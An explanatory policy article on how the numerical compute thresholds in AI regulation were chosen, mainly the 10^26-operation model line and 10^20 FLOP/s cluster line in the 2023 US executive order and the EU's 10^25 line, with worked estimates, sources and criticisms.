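# How the specific numerical values of AI regulatory thresholds were chosen

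## What compute thresholds measure and how to judge a chosen number

A compute threshold is a rule that takes effect when training an AI model uses more than a stated amount of arithmetic. Developers who exceed that amount have extra obligations, such as notifying a government, handing over test results or guarding the model against theft. Similar rules, which also require someone to choose a number, are based on training cost in dollars, annual revenue, or how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task.

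The US and the EU settled on the two best-known thresholds within six weeks of each other at the end of 2023, and the two differ by a factor of ten. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) required companies to report to the US government on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An EU negotiating draft of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), presumed that any model above 10^25 had "high impact capabilities" and therefore posed systemic risk. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* dates the political agreement on the EU's AI Act to the night of 8–9 December.

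The US order and the EU draft covered similar risks. The US order required the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully) on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. The EU draft listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves, but it also included discrimination and disinformation.

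The duties differed more. The US order mostly required reports, while the EU draft required evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that, other things equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold, so that they apply to fewer models. By that reasoning, the EU threshold should have been the higher of the two, which makes the gap odder.

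### Operations, and operations per second

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on the kind of number computers use for fractions. Total FLOP measure how much work a training run took, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a chip or data centre can do that work. A law review article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

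Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s at a precision common in training, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Real training runs never reach top speed, and the share of it they achieve is called utilisation. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the seconds of use and the utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the percentage in the Commission's examples, 10,000 A100s would need about eleven weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^26.

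Total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse in print. The US order uses both, setting thresholds of 10^26 total operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of computers. The first is an amount of computation and the second is a rate, so neither can be called stricter than the other. The abbreviation "FLOPS" adds to the confusion because many engineers read it as "per second". Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* used it for both totals in December 2023, when it pointed out that the EU figure was lower than the American one.

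### Why arithmetic stands in for capability

Training compute became a proxy because of scaling laws, the empirical finding that models improve predictably as they are trained with more compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicted the next token in text it had not seen. Loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute grew, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. When compute was allocated optimally, the curve was L = (C₀/C)^0.050, where L is loss, C is compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. On that fit, the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds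 corresponds to an 11% lower loss. The exponent comes from particular data and from models far smaller than those the rules were meant for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such curves as local empirical models whose slope can change from one experiment to the next.

Regulators care about loss only as an indicator of risk. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is tight, and they call the result a "very crude proxy". Capabilities can improve abruptly as compute increases. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The risk from a given capability also depends on who wants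 to misuse the model and how well society can absorb an attack, neither of which can be inferred from the compute total.

Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and cannot reduce it, with the same algorithms, without getting a weaker model. Tests of dangerous capability track risk better, but they can only be run once there is a model to test. Most defenders of compute thresholds therefore give them a modest role. Heim and Koessler want to use them as an "initial filter" to identify models that deserve a closer look, and to leave the choice of safeguards to later tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

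The proxy has weakened over time. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimated that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in compute. A model can also do more by computing longer when it answers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds do not count this compute.

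The newest evidence comes from the companies. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss itself as a shared measure for safety standards and published figures for OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Their chart plots loss against release date, not compute, so it can't show how much of the fall came from larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, but says it misses the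 reinforcement learning that follows. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a rule using the American threshold would not cover them.

### Six times parameters times tokens

For most language models anyone can estimate the total on the back of an envelope:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

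The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, which runs the token through the model, takes about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, or four. Kaplan and colleagues, who give this derivation, ignore a term that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, because it is small in large models. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The European Commission accepts the formula for large, standard "dense" models. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the usual practice, followed in *UberWeb* (2026), is to count only the active ones.

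Meta's Llama 3 family is a good worked example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the models' sizes and the amount of training text.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Over 10^23? | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | yes | no | no |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | yes | yes | no |

The 10^23 column shows the level above which a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The US order also had a 10^23 threshold, but only for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25, so its heavier duties apply to the larger Llama model but not the smaller one. Neither model reaches the main US threshold of 10^26. The smaller model would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to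 cross 10^25, and the larger one about 41 trillion to cross 10^26.

Parameter count alone would have been a poor guide. Chinchilla, an earlier model, also had 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, which puts it at only 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eleventh of the Llama figure. Crossing 10^25 FLOP also doesn't mark any visible break in ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.6 and the 405-billion-parameter one scored 87.3. The scores are close partly because Meta used the large model to improve the smaller ones after pretraining, which the formula doesn't count.

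### Above, at or below the frontier

A threshold's position relative to existing models matters more than its absolute value. Heim and Koessler distinguish three such positions and give compute ranges for them as of mid-2024.

A threshold above the frontier, at 10^26 to 10^27 operations, covers only models trained with more compute than any yet built. It is meant to alert regulators early to systems whose abilities nobody can predict. It burdens very few companies but may miss a dangerous model already in use. A threshold at the frontier, at 10^25 to 10^26, covers the best current models. That makes sense if those models already show warning signs, or if a government wants to independently verify a company's assurance that they don't. A threshold below the frontier, at 10^24 to 10^25, gives a wide margin of safety but covers many models that will turn out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler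 put the US order in the highest range and the EU Act in the middle one.

That partly resolves the puzzle, because the Americans wanted notice of future models while the Europeans wanted to impose duties on existing ones. But this is an interpretation of the numbers made months afterwards, not testimony about why anyone chose them.

The bands also shift over time. Training compute for notable models had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace the frontier rises tenfold in about twenty months. A fixed threshold that starts above the frontier will soon be level with it and later below it, even if regulators change nothing. Uncertainty about later improvements makes the bands even less precise. Heim and Koessler suggest that a regulator might add a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" to account for better techniques after pretraining. That buffer is as large as the gap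 between the EU and US thresholds, so two regulators with the same concerns could have ended up at 10^25 and 10^26 just by treating the buffer differently.

### What a number can rest on

Reasons for picking one value over another come in a handful of kinds.

- An existing model. The regulator finds the compute of a model it already worries about and sets the line just beneath it. In Heim and Koessler's view, a line at 10^25 in 2024 should mean that someone had concluded that models like GPT-4 needed oversight.
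- A cost. Heim and Koessler price 10^25 operations at about $7 million and 10^26 at about $70 million, assuming Nvidia H100 chips at $1.80 an hour and leaving out staff and experiments. A line can then spare small firms, at least for a while: the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.
- Headroom, the gap between the line and the largest known training run. It gives a government time to prepare before the first model arrives. The size of the gap still needs a reason (why ten times and not three?).
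- A measured harm or capability, meaning evidence that models start to do something dangerous near that value. This would be the best foundation, and for compute it is the hardest to come by, since Heim and Koessler concede "high uncertainty" about the risk at any given amount. A regulator can also drop compute and test for the capability directly. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 does so for hacking, with a classified benchmarking process to decide which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
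- A copied precedent. Companies can then do one calculation for two laws, but the second law inherits the first one's number along with its date.
- A bargain. In the EU talks, Morrison Foerster reported, Germany and France had opposed any regulation of general-purpose models. A number that such parties can all sign may be sensible, but it need not correspond to any technical fact.

Several possible reasons usually fit the same number. The largest training runs are also the most expensive and tend to produce the most capable models, so a threshold set some way above GPT-4's training compute will also correspond to a roughly round cost. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of why a number was chosen. Unless the people who chose it wrote down why, any reason assigned to them is an inference.

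### Four questions to ask of a threshold

The first test of a chosen number is whether anyone published a reason for it, because outsiders can check and dispute a published reason. The European Commission published its reasoning for the 10^23 threshold, with estimates for eight models of around a billion parameters. The section of the US order that contains the 10^26 threshold includes no such explanation.

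A threshold can also be judged by how many models it covered when it was chosen. On 9 December 2023, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) knew of only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above 10^25 FLOP, and judged the threshold too high. Someone who wanted to cover only frontier models could see the same short list as a sign of success. The count doesn't settle that disagreement, but it helps avoid judging the threshold in hindsight, since a number that later became outdated may still have been reasonable when it was set.

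The third question is whether anyone could measure the quantity as precisely as the rule required. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, which is enough to tell 10^25 from 10^26 but not to tell whether a run of 9 × 10^24 is above or below 10^25. Heim and Koessler list the possibility of independent checking among the advantages of compute, since cloud providers can see how much their customers use, yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined still relied on developers' own figures. Capability thresholds also need to be measurable. Sixteen companies accepted this at the Seoul summit in May 2024, in commitments quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025): "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

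The last consideration is whether the number could be revised, which both 2023 texts allowed. The US order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, with 10^26 applying until the first definition. The EU draft allowed the Commission to amend its threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". In Heim and Koessler's analysis, better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because the same compute then yields a more capable model, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because smaller firms start to cross it. The EU draft named both developments but did not specify what the Commission should do when they happen together.

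## The 10^26 operations line in the 2023 US executive order

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A company had to report its training plans, who possessed the model's weights (the parameters that training produces), how it protected the training process and the weights against attack or theft, and how the model performed in red-teaming. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from industry.

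That definition was hard to apply. In *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, Henshall (2023) reported the view of Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, that experts did not yet know how to identify such models. The order therefore set an interim threshold. Section 4.2(b), as printed in the Federal Register, applied the duty to any model whose training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" until "such technical conditions are defined". The Secretary had to write the lasting criteria after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

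The words "integer or floating-point" matter because hardware can also do training arithmetic on whole numbers, which a count of floating-point operations would leave out. The wording also confused at least one early reader, David Vorick, who is quoted in *Reactions to the Executive Order* as taking the order's 10^23 figure for biological models to be a separate limit on integer operations.

The order also uses 10^26 in section 4.2(c), which required Commerce to propose rules making US cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could help with malicious hacking. Until Commerce defined which models those were, the test was 10^26 operations, this time combined with a minimum size for the computing cluster. Neither figure is likely to have come from evidence about a particular danger, since the order uses the same value for two different concerns.

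### Where the number had appeared before

The figure appeared almost four months before the order in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. An appendix on how a law might define dangerous models uses it in two examples. In the first, a regulator could assume that any foundation model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP might have dangerous capabilities. In the second, a regulator could exempt everything trained with less than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", so that small companies and academics would know the law did not apply to them.

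To justify a threshold as a trigger, a regulator needs some reason to think that models above it could be dangerous. Using the same number to exempt models below it requires good reason to think that those models are not dangerous, including ones that nobody has built yet.

Anderljung and colleagues did not claim to have either kind of evidence for 10^26. They wrote that nobody had a rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous, that no existing broad model seemed to be, and that they had no "definite recommendation". If every existing model is safe enough, a threshold above all of them makes sense, but they did not use that argument in the appendix to arrive at 10^26 in particular. Their most specific statement there is a footnote that puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP at close to $100 million or more for the computing alone. Cost mattered to them because a developer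 who can afford that much compute can also afford to comply with regulation.

They also expected better algorithms to make models below the line more capable every year, so they suggested a threshold that falls by a formula, much as US law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. Someone could also take an openly released model from below the line and train it further until the total passed 10^26 operations, so they suggested minimal rules on open release starting one or two orders of magnitude lower. The order included neither a falling threshold nor a lower one for open release.

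*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of anyone buying very large amounts of computing, as banks do with their clients. It suggested setting the first threshold at the compute used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. This would have covered only a handful of models. Egan and Heim took GPT-4's estimated training cost of $50 million as a sign that the affected developers could bear the burden. The government would review the threshold regularly, lowering it if algorithms improved and perhaps raising it if society got better at coping with the risks.

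Egan and Heim's paper came out in the same month as the order, probably too late to influence it, but it is useful evidence of what informed people considered reasonable at the time. Section 4.2(c) of the order set up a similar scheme for foreign customers, with a threshold about five times higher than the one Egan and Heim proposed.

The best lead on who drafted the reporting duty is the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. The letter is a partisan attack on the order, but it includes a RAND spokesperson's more modest account, that the organisation gave initial recommendations for some provisions. The senator also asserted that the order adopted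 all six recommendations from Senate testimony by RAND's Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*.

Matheny had urged the government in Senate testimony to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. The order did that, so RAND is a plausible source for the mechanism. None of this establishes who chose 10^26 or why.

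### What officials said

Neither the order nor the rule Commerce later proposed gives a reason for 10^26, and the White House seems never to have published one. In anonymous briefings, officials did describe the effect they intended.

On a press call the day Biden signed the order, a senior official told reporters that it would not affect systems trained by graduate students "or even professors". MeriTalk also quoted the official as saying: "My understanding is that it will not catch any systems currently on the market." The official called the requirement a forward-looking measure for the next generation of models. CIO Dive linked the same remark to the threshold, though it mistook 10^26 for a rate per second. Scharre, who had attended a briefing, told Henshall that an official there had said the threshold was meant to exclude current models and would probably cover the next generation of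 leading ones.

Some testimony, and not only inference, therefore supports the idea that the line was drawn above existing models, but the testimony is weak. "My understanding is" doesn't sound like someone who picked the number, and Scharre was repeating what somebody else had said.

Many other numbers would also have met the stated aim. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations and GPT-4 an estimated 2 × 10^25, roughly 64 times as many. Another jump of that size would have put GPT-4's successor near 1.3 × 10^27. Any threshold between GPT-4 and that figure would have excluded the current generation and covered the next. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1.6 × 10^26. The drafters could have chosen 10^26 simply because it was a round number well above GPT-4 and well below its successor, or they could have taken it from the July paper. The record doesn't show which explanation is correct,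 and both may be.

### How far the line was above GPT-4

OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute. Henshall called GPT-4 the most capable public model of the time and reported that the research organisation Epoch estimated its training compute at about a fifth of the threshold. An outside estimate like this could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could be as low as about 4% of the threshold or as high as roughly the threshold itself.

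| GPT-4's training compute | Headroom below 10^26 | Time for the frontier to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 (low) | 25-fold | about 28 months |
| 2 × 10^25 (middle) | 5-fold | about 14 months |
| 10^26 (high) | none | no time at all |

The last column assumes that GPT-4 was still the largest run in October 2023 and that training compute kept doubling every six months, the rate Epoch had found for the previous decade. Companies probably had larger runs under way by then, so the real waits would have been somewhat shorter.

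"Just above existing models" fits only the middle estimate of GPT-4's compute. If the low estimate was right, a company could have trained a model with twenty times GPT-4's compute without reporting it to the government. The high estimate would have put GPT-4 right at the line, where a tiny difference in the figure would have determined whether the official was correct that no system on the market would be caught. Officials may have had better information, since the companies could have told them the true figure in private, but anyone relying on public sources could not have checked the assurance.

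Techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, according to estimates by other researchers that Heim and Koessler cite. By that measure, such techniques could have closed even a fivefold gap between GPT-4 and the threshold without a new training run.

### The number as it looked in October 2023

Some early critics thought the line was too high. One, quoted in *On the Executive Order*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called 10^26 "extremely high for a reporting requirement" and hoped the government would lower it. The commentary disagreed on political grounds. It argued that the reaction would have been bad if the order had immediately affected companies beyond the major labs, and that a much lower line would also have been hard to get accepted inside the Biden administration. Samuel Hammond, an economist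 at the Foundation for American Innovation, also defended the threshold in *Reactions to the Executive Order*. He thought a compute threshold was already the light-touch option because it singled out the few labs attempting the most advanced systems, though he expected many people to say that government should regulate only the uses of AI.

Given what people knew when the order was issued, 10^26 operations was a defensible early-warning threshold. It was probably above every model in use, it would probably start to matter within a year or two, and the Secretary of Commerce could change it without asking Congress. It is much harder to defend as a boundary between safe and dangerous models. Nobody had measured a dangerous capability that appears near 10^26 operations, and nobody in government claimed to have done so. The order made it easy to confuse the two purposes because it defined the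 models it covered by their dangerous abilities but identified them by the number of operations used in training.

The stronger complaint is that the threshold was too high. The duty was light, so applying it to a few more models would have done little harm. A threshold at GPT-4's level, as Egan and Heim suggested, would have given Commerce some models to learn from before the next generation arrived. The argument for a higher threshold was mainly political, and the officials who made the choice were better placed to judge that argument than their critics were.

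### The charge of arbitrariness

By the following summer, California legislators had copied the number into SB 1047, a safety bill that imposed much heavier duties than the order, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was fighting both the bill and the Biden administration's approach. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press article published by ABC News in September 2024, described the dispute over the number and reported that the people who had written such rules admitted they were an imperfect starting point for telling the best current systems from the next generation.

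Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, made the popular version of the complaint on a podcast: "what if that’s the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" This objection mostly doesn't apply to the executive order, because a company that trained such a model would have had to report it and could then have continued. It would be stronger if reporting led to a ban, but the law was unclear on whether it could. Hammond told Henshall that he expected the government to intervene if a model was dangerous, and perhaps even order its deletion. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force and Army, thought that using the Defense Production Act that way would be "a stretch". The order did not specify what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed its safety tests.

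In a July 2024 paper, Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for treating compute as a proxy for risk and predicted that the existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce that risk. Raman and colleagues drew on work from the same lab to list ways of making a model more capable without using more compute, including better data and new architectures. They also noted that developers lacked a clear method for counting operations across different kinds of system. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told the Associated Press that the metric had emerged in "good faith" but was starting to become obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models.

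Defenders of compute thresholds conceded much of this. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, called compute "sort of the best thing we have". He accepted that thresholds didn't capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing. Hooker's objection is strongest against treating 10^26 as a measurement of danger, and weaker against a rule that uses the number only to decide whom to ask for information, since regulators still need some way to choose before a model exists.

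Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the California bill, went further in defending the number. He wrote to Andreessen Horowitz that the line was "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" already known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. This is the same exemption as in the July 2023 appendix, but it now had some evidence behind it, because developers had since tested the public models for hazardous capabilities. Those tests covered only models that existed in 2024, so they could not show that a later model trained below 10^26 operations with better algorithms would also lack that ability.

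Critics also object that nothing special happens at 10^26, even if compute is a sensible thing to measure. The Institute for Law & AI answered this kind of criticism in comments on a draft report on AI policy for California. It argued that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is arbitrary too, and governments set speed limits anyway. That is a good answer to someone who asks why the threshold wasn't 1.1 × 10^26, but it doesn't help much with the choice between 10^25 and 10^26, which differ by a factor of ten and cover different sets of companies.

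The best reply in the order's case is that a reporting duty needs only a coarse filter, because reporting a harmless model takes little work. Commerce estimated that its proposed reporting survey would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among fifteen companies, the most it thought might be affected, that is about 330 hours each. This is trivial beside the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler calculated 10^26 operations of computing would cost.

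This reply answers Horowitz and weakens Hooker's objection, but it also supports the critics who wanted a lower line. If reporting a harmless model is so little trouble, the government could have accepted reports on more of them. A higher line makes the more serious mistake more likely, which is that a dangerous model falls below it and its developer doesn't have to tell the government.

Any published line also gives developers a reason to stay below it. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall this within two days of the signing, and added that developers would be more tempted if reporting put trade secrets at risk. Egan and Heim pointed to a precedent in banking. When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs across days and accounts, and Congress eventually tightened the law against it. An AI developer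 could similarly try to split a large training project into smaller ones. A modest advantage of setting the line some way above the largest models was that few companies had any reason to try this in 2023.

### What happened to it

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), to make reporting quarterly. Companies would have to give notice of any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned to start within six months. The proposed rule also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, because a company's total could otherwise have differed by a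 factor of two depending on how it counted.

This was the government's chance to replace the placeholder with a considered figure, or at least to explain it. The bureau was willing to adjust the order's numbers, since it changed a detail in the definition of a reportable computing cluster, but it kept 10^26 for models without giving a reason. It said the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters combined, a wide range given that it had been surveying those companies since January. Confidentiality may partly explain this, because the law protected what companies submitted.

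The larger Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, was trained with a little over a third of the threshold number of operations. In September the Associated Press reported that no publicly available model had crossed 10^26, though some companies had probably begun building one. No model released before the order was revoked is publicly known to have crossed it. Companies may still have reported runs that the public never heard about, since the duty covered plans as well as finished models.

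President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished the rule. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that he signed a replacement three days later that effectively ended the testing requirements. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the revocation as the start of a year in which his administration dismantled Biden's safety efforts. The order had lasted almost fifteen months. On the middle estimate of GPT-4's compute, frontier models needed about that long to reach the line, so the duty ended at about the time it would have begun to apply to released models.

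After the order ended, the 10^26 figure remained in several later laws and in arguments about what should replace it. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, on why the benchmarking process in Executive Order 14409 of 2026 is classified. He bet that officials were hiding that they would not be able to agree on a threshold better than 10^26.

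## The 10^20 operations-per-second line for computing clusters

The 2023 order also required reports on very large computing clusters, which are groups of machines networked to work on one job. Only companies had to report models, but the order's text in the Federal Register extended the cluster requirement to individuals and organisations of any kind. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power to the government, even if they trained no models.

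Until the Secretary of Commerce decided what counted as large enough, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They were "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links joins them through other machines.
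- It had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The order doesn't explain the networking condition, but the likely reason is that chips training a model together constantly exchange results and sit idle when the network is slow. A building full of loosely linked servers could have the same theoretical total speed as a cluster with a fast network and still be far worse at training.

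A cluster's theoretical maximum speed is easy to calculate by multiplying the number of chips by the top speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Its real speed also depends on its memory and network. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) considered using memory and network as triggers for a worldwide pause on AI training, but found them too complex and variable.

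### Why hardware owners had to report

The government did publish a reason for collecting reports from cluster owners, in a rule that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The Defense Production Act concerns the ability of American industry to supply national defence, so BIS wanted to know how many US companies were developing powerful models, planned to, or had "the computing hardware necessary" to do so. This information would help the government decide whether to stimulate development. On this reasoning, a large cluster is industrial capacity that the government should know about even if nobody is using it to train anything.

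Reports from owners would also have had some practical advantages that BIS didn't mention. Many developers rent their computing from cloud companies, so the government could have compared the developer's account of an activity with the cloud company's. A cluster also takes months to build, so its construction gives earlier warning than the start of a training run.

### The link to 10^26

Neither the order nor the proposed rule gives a reason for choosing 10^20. The figure was most likely derived from the model threshold of 10^26 operations, though this is an inference. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to train a model at that threshold. At 40% utilisation, it would take 29 days.

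The order gives some reason to treat the numbers as a pair. Its test for reporting foreign cloud customers applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and was done on a cluster that met all three conditions.

Among powers of ten, 10^20 is also the only one that gives a plausible length for a training run:

| Cluster's theoretical top speed | Time to 10^26 at full speed | Time at 40% utilisation |
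|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 116 days | 289 days |
| 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 39 days | 96 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.2 days | 2.9 days |

But if the aim was to find every cluster that could train a 10^26 model, the line was too high. In comments on how often the proposed rule should require companies to report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, noted that large training runs often take months (MIRI 2024). A developer willing to wait about three months would need only 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have a combined top speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s in the usual 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, that cluster could have reached 10^26 operations in about six months without its owner having to report it.

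The drafters may instead have wanted a round number some way above the largest known cluster, as they apparently did for models, and this explanation fits about as well. In June 2023 the start-up Inflection AI announced that it was building what it called the largest AI cluster in the world, with 22,000 H100s. Its speed would have been about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the line was between four and five times higher. Similarly, the model threshold was about five times higher than the middle estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Both explanations could be true, since a cluster several times larger than any in use could train a model several times larger in a similar time.

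### How many chips make 10^20

A chip's top speed depends on the number format, which the order doesn't specify. Computers can store each number in 16 bits, or in 8 bits with less precision, and an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on the 8-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises a speed "with sparsity", which is double the ordinary speed in either format. It applies when two of every four values in part of the calculation are zero and the chip can skip them. Ordinary calculations without this shortcut are called dense.

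Nvidia's specifications for the H100 and for the B200, a chip from its next generation, give these approximate totals:

| Number format | H100s needed for 10^20 FLOP/s | B200s needed for 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 101,000 | 44,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 50,500 | 22,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,300 | 11,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | not supported | 11,000 |

The same legal threshold could thus mean 101,000 H100s or a quarter as many. Inflection's planned cluster would reach 22% of the line in dense 16-bit arithmetic but 87% in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. The phrase "for training AI" might rule out formats that developers use only to run finished models, but developers can train in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so the phrase doesn't settle which format to count.

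The model threshold is less affected by this problem. Training compute, estimated as six times parameters times tokens, is the same at any numerical precision, although training at lower precision finishes sooner.

BIS already had a way to handle number formats. In October 2023, the same month as the order, it revised its export controls on AI chips to use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores almost the same in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, because it runs about twice as fast on half as many bits. A similar formula for clusters would have removed most of the ambiguity, or the order could simply have specified dense 16-bit arithmetic.

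The ambiguity soon mattered. On 2 September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had switched on Colossus, a training cluster of 100,000 H100s. Its theoretical speed was 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, about 1% below the line, but almost twice the line in 8-bit arithmetic.

Colossus later grew to about 200,000 chips, which put it above the line in any of these formats. Several other companies have since built or announced sites with hundreds of thousands of newer chips, so the line no longer covers only the largest clusters. There is no official public count of clusters above it. The government would have had a count under the reporting duty, but the public might not have seen it, because the law kept companies' answers confidential.

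### The 2024 revision

The proposed rule would have required owners to notify BIS each quarter if they had acquired, developed or come into possession of a qualifying cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. An owner with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

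BIS kept the figure of 10^20 but changed the definition around it in several ways. It added the words "without sparsity", which ruled out the lowest of the three H100 counts. The rule counted a multiplication plus an addition as two operations, the same convention Nvidia uses for its advertised speeds. These changes removed two possible factor-of-two disagreements. The disagreement between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic remained, and 4-bit arithmetic added another on newer chips.

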